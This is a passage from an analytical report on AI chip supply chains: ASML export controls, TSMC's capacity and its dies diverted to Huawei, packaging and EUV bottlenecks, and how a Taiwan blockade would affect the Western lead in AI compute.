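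Morningstar thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines that stricter controls would keep out of China to other customers, and the worldwide shortage of equipment since then makes that more likely. Losing the Chinese sales would hurt ASML more in a downturn, when other customers stop ordering.

Toolmakers can't replace lost servicing revenue by turning to other customers, because the machines stay in China. If a fifth of ASML's servicing income comes from China, that is about €2.2 billion a year at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. ASML's entire Chinese business is now only about a fifth of its revenue, so servicing there can't bring in the 25% of income that ChinaTalk gives as the upper limit for allied companies.

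China could also retaliate, as it quickly did after earlier American measures, most obviously by restricting rare earth exports. ASML had little trouble with the export restrictions of 2025, but a longer or complete cut-off would be harder to withstand. Carmakers, defence companies and makers of electric motors use far more rare earths than ASML, so most of the harm would fall on companies outside the chip industry.

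ChinaTalk thinks China might hold back from retaliating because the ban would come from Congress. Trump's negotiators could say they had no power to withdraw it, so Beijing would have less to gain from pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an earlier law had been useful in this way because he could refer Chinese complaints to them. ChinaTalk concedes that China might impose restrictions anyway to discourage the next bill.

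The 150-day deadline would also let Beijing pressure other governments. During those months, the Netherlands and Japan would have to choose between adopting the bans themselves and waiting for Washington to impose them. China could threaten to withhold rare earths from whichever moved first. Both could then find it safer to let Washington act and take the blame, even though the sponsors wrote the deadline to get them to act on their own.

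## TSMC's role on both sides and how fast it can expand

Stricter controls on chipmaking machines would limit what China can make. The size of the lead also depends on how many chips the Western side makes, and TSMC makes nearly all the important ones. Until recently Huawei also depended on TSMC, which made millions of the processor dies in Huawei's Ascend chips.

### One foundry behind the Western lead

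TSMC makes Nvidia's processor dies and does much of their packaging. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) says that TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, which is plausible, though the newsletter gives no source. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked about the different kinds of AI processor, and C. C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, answered that "all of them are in TSMC". Google and AMD also have their AI chips made there, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to one of these rivals still depends on TSMC.

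Nvidia needs surprisingly few wafers for the number of chips it makes. A wafer has room for about 60 whole dies of the maximum size, 850 mm². If two thirds of them are good enough to sell, including some with a few broken cores switched off, one wafer supplies 20 two-die chips. Nvidia would then need about 25,000 wafers a month to make the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from it in 2026. It would need about 33,000 a month if half the dies were usable, or about 20,000 if four fifths were.

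Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips require roughly 6,000 to 11,000 wafers a month. Nvidia uses only about two to five times as many wafers as Huawei but gets 26 times the computing power. Each Nvidia wafer provides about five to 14 times as much computing power as one of Huawei's because of TSMC's denser process, better yields and Nvidia's designs. For China to match Nvidia by volume alone, SMIC would have to make far more wafers for AI chips than TSMC does.

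### The roadmap

Nvidia's Rubin chips use N3P, an improved 3 nm process. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Feynman, to use the 1.6 nm-class A16 process in 2028. Epoch dates the next process, A14, to 2029, but TSMC plans volume production in 2028. Compared with TSMC's 2 nm process, A14 should be 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and should fit close to 20% more transistors in the same area.

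These gains are modest for a process that takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production. Packages are growing much faster. The table starts from Epoch's figures for the largest CoWoS package, in multiples of the maximum die area. The last column is the area of a 300 mm wafer divided by the area of the package.

| Year | Largest package, in maximum-size dies | Area | Packages per wafer, by area |
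|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 mm² | 15 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,100 mm² | almost 9 |
| 2028 | 14 | 11,900 mm² | almost 6 |

The real numbers are lower, because large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. A customer that moves from the 2026 size to the 2028 size needs more than two and a half times as much packaging capacity for the same number of chips. Each larger chip does more work, but TSMC has to expand packaging capacity faster than the number of chips grows.

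By October 2026, TSMC was mass-producing packages about five times the maximum die size and developing versions nine and 14 times that size, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a transcript of the company's third-quarter call. TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel to keep costs down.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then one of Huawei's best AI chips, and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, so TSMC told the American government and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

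SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. These leaked dies kept Huawei's AI business supplied for two years. At about 80 whole dies of 665 mm² per wafer, making them would take at least 36,000 wafers, or about twice as many if half the dies were faulty. TSMC ships roughly 13 million wafers a year, so the orders were well under 1% of its business.

The layout and customer name that a foundry receives don't show who will end up with the finished chip. But few products need millions of 665 mm² processor dies, so the size of the orders could have raised suspicion.

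Washington responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or below. In January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo and made foundries responsible for checking what they were making. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion.

By then most of the dies were already in China. SemiAnalysis expected in September 2025 that Huawei would use up its stock within nine months, and in Epoch's model it also runs out in 2026. A rough calculation supports both estimates. SemiAnalysis' figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 1.3 million Ascends, including both single-die 910Bs and two-die 910Cs. If a fifth of the packages failed and every die came from TSMC, those chips used between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies. At most about 440,000 would have been left for 2026, enough for some 180,000 910Cs. Epoch expects Huawei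 to make 430,000 910Cs that year, so SMIC would have to supply the dies for most of them. The stock would last longer if SMIC had made the dies for some of the earlier chips.

### What the diversion says about Chinese self-sufficiency

TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. Sales in those years are therefore almost no guide to how many AI dies SMIC could make, although many people took them as a sign of China's growing independence. Any projection of China's own production from those sales was partly based on TSMC's output.

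Evidence about SMIC's technology is more reliable. Teardowns of Huawei's phones found chips that SMIC had made on its own 7 nm-class processes. The Sophgo affair casts doubt only on the volume and yield of SMIC's large AI dies. In 2026, Huawei has to rely mainly on SMIC for these dies for the first time, so the number of Ascend 950s it delivers will be a much better test of both than any earlier evidence.

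Huawei may still be getting some chips from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis believes that TSMC makes the switches that connect the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, with the orders placed through shell companies. It also believes that Huawei's newest server processor, the Kunpeng 930, is made on TSMC's 5 nm process. Neither claim is proven. Huawei would have good reason to do this, because having these chips made elsewhere leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. If SemiAnalysis is right, clusters of SMIC-made Ascends still depend on Taiwanese switches.

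### What Chinese designers may still order

American rules let some Chinese companies use TSMC. SemiAnalysis notes that the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi have their processors made there. Huawei and other blacklisted companies can't use TSMC, and the January 2025 rule limits what the rest can order.

Under that rule, a foundry must presume that any processor made on a 16 nm-class or newer process is a restricted AI chip. The exception most useful to Chinese designers covers finished chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the count. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The rule applies to Samsung too.

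At N3P's density of about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would fit on 134 mm². That is plenty for a phone processor, since Xiaomi's first 3 nm one, released in 2025, has 19 billion, but far too few for a leading AI chip. The two dies of an Ascend 950 could hold about 90 billion even on SMIC's less dense process. A designer can't get around the limit by splitting the processor into small dies, because the rule counts all the transistors in the finished package.

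The rule depends on foundries and packaging companies reporting honestly and on customers identifying themselves truthfully. Counting transistors is easier than tracing owners, so a disguised order for large AI dies should now be much harder to place, though one for switches or small server processors might still be accepted.

### How fast TSMC is growing

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it kept the new range in October. Even the low end of that range is more than the $49.3 billion China spent on chipmaking equipment in 2025, although TSMC's budget also pays for buildings. It is also more than the whole third round of China's state chip fund. For 2027, 张 reports an average forecast of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

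Some of the increase won't produce any extra chips, since Wei gave the rising price of machines as the second reason for it, after demand. But capacity is clearly growing. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. For AI processors, the additions at 3 nm matter more until Feynman arrives:

| New 3 nm factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
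| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, another factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, so four more 3 nm factories are a sign of how far demand has exceeded its plans. It is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm.

These additions look large enough to cover Nvidia's growth. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If Rubin is half as fast at FP8 as at FP4, each chip counts as almost nine H100s, compared with an average of 3.9 for Nvidia's 2026 chips. Switching all production to Rubin would more than double the total without making more chips. To reach Epoch's 2028 figure, Nvidia would then need about 11 million chips, or 47,000 wafers a month on the earlier assumptions. The increase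 of 22,000 wafers a month from 2026 is about the output TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona factory.

But Nvidia has to compete for those wafers. AI agents increase demand for ordinary server processors, which use the same advanced processes, and Apple, AMD and Google want more wafers too. An analyst on TSMC's July call said he and his colleagues assumed demand at 3 nm and below was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big".

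Customers have a reason to exaggerate their needs during a shortage, and Wei acknowledged this. He said he believed that each of them told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore sends its own teams to check how far American data centres have got and whether they have power. In October it reported that the results of these checks were good. TSMC profits from optimism about AI, but it would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand, so its spending is more convincing evidence of future demand than its forecasts.

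### EUV machines

New advanced factories all need ASML's EUV scanners. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 104 to 110 in 2028, depending on whether the second 30% applies to the 2026 figure or the 2027 one.

ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025, which would make the growth 35%. But StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) gives growth of more than 45% for the standard machines, which implies that ASML sold fewer than 45 of them in 2025. The rest of the 48 were presumably High-NA machines.

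ASML now says its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand, and it is looking for ways to expand beyond what it has announced, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) attributes the shortage to AI. TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to expansion in July, but in October he described the supply of equipment as tight.

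Nvidia's processors need very few EUV scanners. If each wafer takes 20 EUV exposures and a scanner runs half the time at 230 wafers an hour, it makes about 83,000 exposures a month, and six scanners can handle Nvidia's 25,000 wafers a month. A shortage of scanners limits the whole industry's growth, but TSMC could protect its AI customers for quite a while by giving them priority over makers of phones and computers.

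### Memory and packaging

Judging by their orders for machines, the allied memory makers are expanding even faster than the foundries. ASML expected its system sales for memory to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic, according to StatementDog. High prices for both ordinary DRAM and HBM are driving the expansion. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's own was 67.7%. Such high margins reflect short supply, and they give SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron both the money and the reason to build. But machines ordered in 2026 will mostly add to memory supply in 2027 or later.

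Packaging was the tightest limit in the middle of 2026. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because customers who can package chips elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC. That suggests TSMC was turning packaging work away.

TSMC's wafers were also in short supply. Half a year earlier, its managers had called wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and the work to convert 5 nm machines shows that the shortage continues. The limits on output are at similar levels, so production soon runs into the next one when one is removed. TSMC spends only 10% to 20% of its budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. The packaging shortage should be easier to relieve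 than the others, because TSMC can shift money towards whatever is short, and packaging lines need neither EUV scanners nor the most expensive kind of factory.

Memory looks like the harder limit to overcome in 2027, when SemiAnalysis expects the DRAM shortage to get worse. By 2028, the supply of EUV scanners may be the main limit.

These limits slow the growth of output that is already very high. Even if they held Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents, Huawei would still be far from matching it in 2028, based on Epoch's projections for Chinese HBM. Ordinary shortages therefore don't threaten the lead, but a sudden halt to chip production in Taiwan would.

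### How much is in Taiwan

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2022, and South Korea had the remaining 31%. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032, largely because of new factories in the United States. The often-quoted figure of 92% is Taiwan's share in 2019.

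Taiwan makes a larger share of AI processors than of all advanced logic chips, because South Korea's share of advanced logic comes from Samsung, which makes few AI processors. If TSMC makes more than 90% of AI processors, and its only factory making them outside Taiwan is its first one in Arizona, Taiwan's share is probably still above 80%. The most advanced packaging is even more concentrated in Taiwan.

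TSMC's expansion will reduce this concentration in Taiwan only slowly. The company plans 13 more factories there over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new ones will be in Taiwan. In April 2025 TSMC said that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below. Its managers have since said that a significant share of 2 nm capacity will be in the United States but that Taiwan will remain the main base.

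A Chinese blockade that kept out fuel tankers could halt Taiwan's chip factories within weeks without damaging them. Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas, its main fuel for electricity. The factories also need imported chemicals, gases and spare parts.

### Arizona, Samsung and Intel

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4 nm-class chips in volume since late 2024, and the first Nvidia Blackwell wafer made there appeared in October 2025. The second factory, for 3 nm, is built, and TSMC is now installing machines in it. In July the company promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The new money pays for at least four more factories, some of them for packaging. Wei refused to give a firm schedule and said it would depend on the market.

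Time and packaging are bigger obstacles to TSMC's expansion abroad than cost. TSMC expects its foreign factories to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years, which it can afford with a margin of about 66%. Nvidia's first Arizona wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would have left the United States with finished dies and no way to turn most of them into chips.

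Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC is also considering production in Texas and may work with Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk. Wei said the talks were at an early stage and that TSMC would have to run any shared factory itself. Such a plant would move production away from Taiwan, but the Western side would still depend on one company.

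Samsung is the most experienced alternative to TSMC. It already sells 2 nm chips, makes its own HBM and has a $16.5 billion contract to produce AI chips for Tesla at a new factory in Texas. But its foundry business is less than a tenth the size of TSMC's, and it has not yet made a leading data-centre processor on the scale of Nvidia's.

Intel has US government support and a 2 nm-class process, 18A, in volume production. It is also ahead of TSMC in using High-NA EUV, which TSMC doesn't plan to use until 2030. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel prints certain layers of some laptop processors with High-NA scanners, with yields that match those of the older machines.

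That lead is of limited help to Intel in making AI processors. A High-NA scanner exposes only about 425 mm² at once, half the usual area. Nvidia's dies are almost twice that size, so Intel would have to stitch two exposures together precisely or ask Nvidia to split its designs into smaller dies. Laptop processors are also much smaller than AI processors, which makes them much easier to produce with good yields. Intel's packaging may become useful sooner than its wafers, because EMIB-T can package dies made by TSMC.

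Nvidia couldn't switch to either company quickly. Wei, who has an interest in saying so, told analysts that a customer needs about five years to get from the first tests at a foundry to full production. A customer in an emergency might need less time, but switching would still be slow because a layout for one foundry's process doesn't work on another's. Engineers have to redo much of the design, make new masks and then learn how to get good yields.

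### What a blockade or war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10% of global output. It estimated that a blockade without a war would reduce global output by about 5%. In the war scenario, China's economy would shrink by 16.7% and America's by 6.7%. Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions and other knock-on effects.

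Rhodium's estimate counts activity that a blockade would disrupt directly, while Bloomberg's models the loss to the whole economy. Both predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's quarterly figures and forecast add up to about $176 billion of revenue for 2026, less than 2% of the $10 trillion. Most of the damage would come from products that other companies couldn't make without TSMC's chips, and from the collapse of trade with China.

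China might hesitate because of its own losses, but that doesn't make the Western lead secure. Its government might accept the losses for political reasons, and an earthquake or a long power failure could also stop production.

### A year without Taiwan's chips

The 2026 baseline is 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. If Taiwan made and packaged no chips for a year, Nvidia's output would depend on how many chips it could have made and packaged elsewhere. We assume that these would all be B300s, which count as about 2.5 H100s each, because Arizona can make 4 nm-class dies but not yet the 3 nm dies that Rubin needs. We also assume that South Korea would keep supplying HBM and that nobody has finished chips in storage.

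The table lists Huawei twice, once at full output and once after losing all foreign memory, because a crisis would probably tighten sanctions and smuggling controls. Without that memory, Huawei makes about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| Share of Nvidia's output that survives | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | B300s needed from outside Taiwan | Nvidia's lead, Huawei unaffected | Nvidia's lead, Huawei without foreign memory |
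|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no crisis) | 23 million | – | 26× | 46× |
| 20% | 4.6 million | 1.8 million | 5× | 9× |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 920,000 | 2.6× | 4.6× |
| 3.8% | 880,000 | 350,000 | none | 1.8× |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Huawei ahead | Huawei ahead |

Matching Huawei would take about 350,000 B300s, and their dies would need only about 1,500 wafers a month. TSMC Arizona could easily supply that while serving other customers, so the outcome would depend on packaging. If Intel and other companies outside Taiwan could package a million B300s in the year, Nvidia would stay ahead, but if they managed only 100,000, Huawei would produce more computing power than Nvidia for the first time. Having American packaging lines ready before a crisis would therefore protect the lead more than building another American wafer factory.

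The table may overstate Huawei's position. SMIC needs Japanese photoresist and regular servicing of its Dutch scanners. Japan and the Netherlands would probably cut off both in a war, though perhaps not in a limited blockade. Huawei's output would then fall too, some months later.

Computers already in use would also keep running through a year without new chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, out of roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. If China added 880,000 and everyone else added none, the rest of the world would still have nearly seven times as many as China. Chinese companies would probably also lose access to the million or so they rent abroad.

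The lead would shrink more if the stoppage were long or the factories were destroyed. Even if the factories survived, TSMC would have to scrap many half-finished wafers and readjust its machines, and new wafers would take more than three months to become chips. A year-long stoppage would therefore mean losing well over a year of production. If TSMC had to rebuild, it would lose production for several years, during which SMIC and CXMT might keep expanding.
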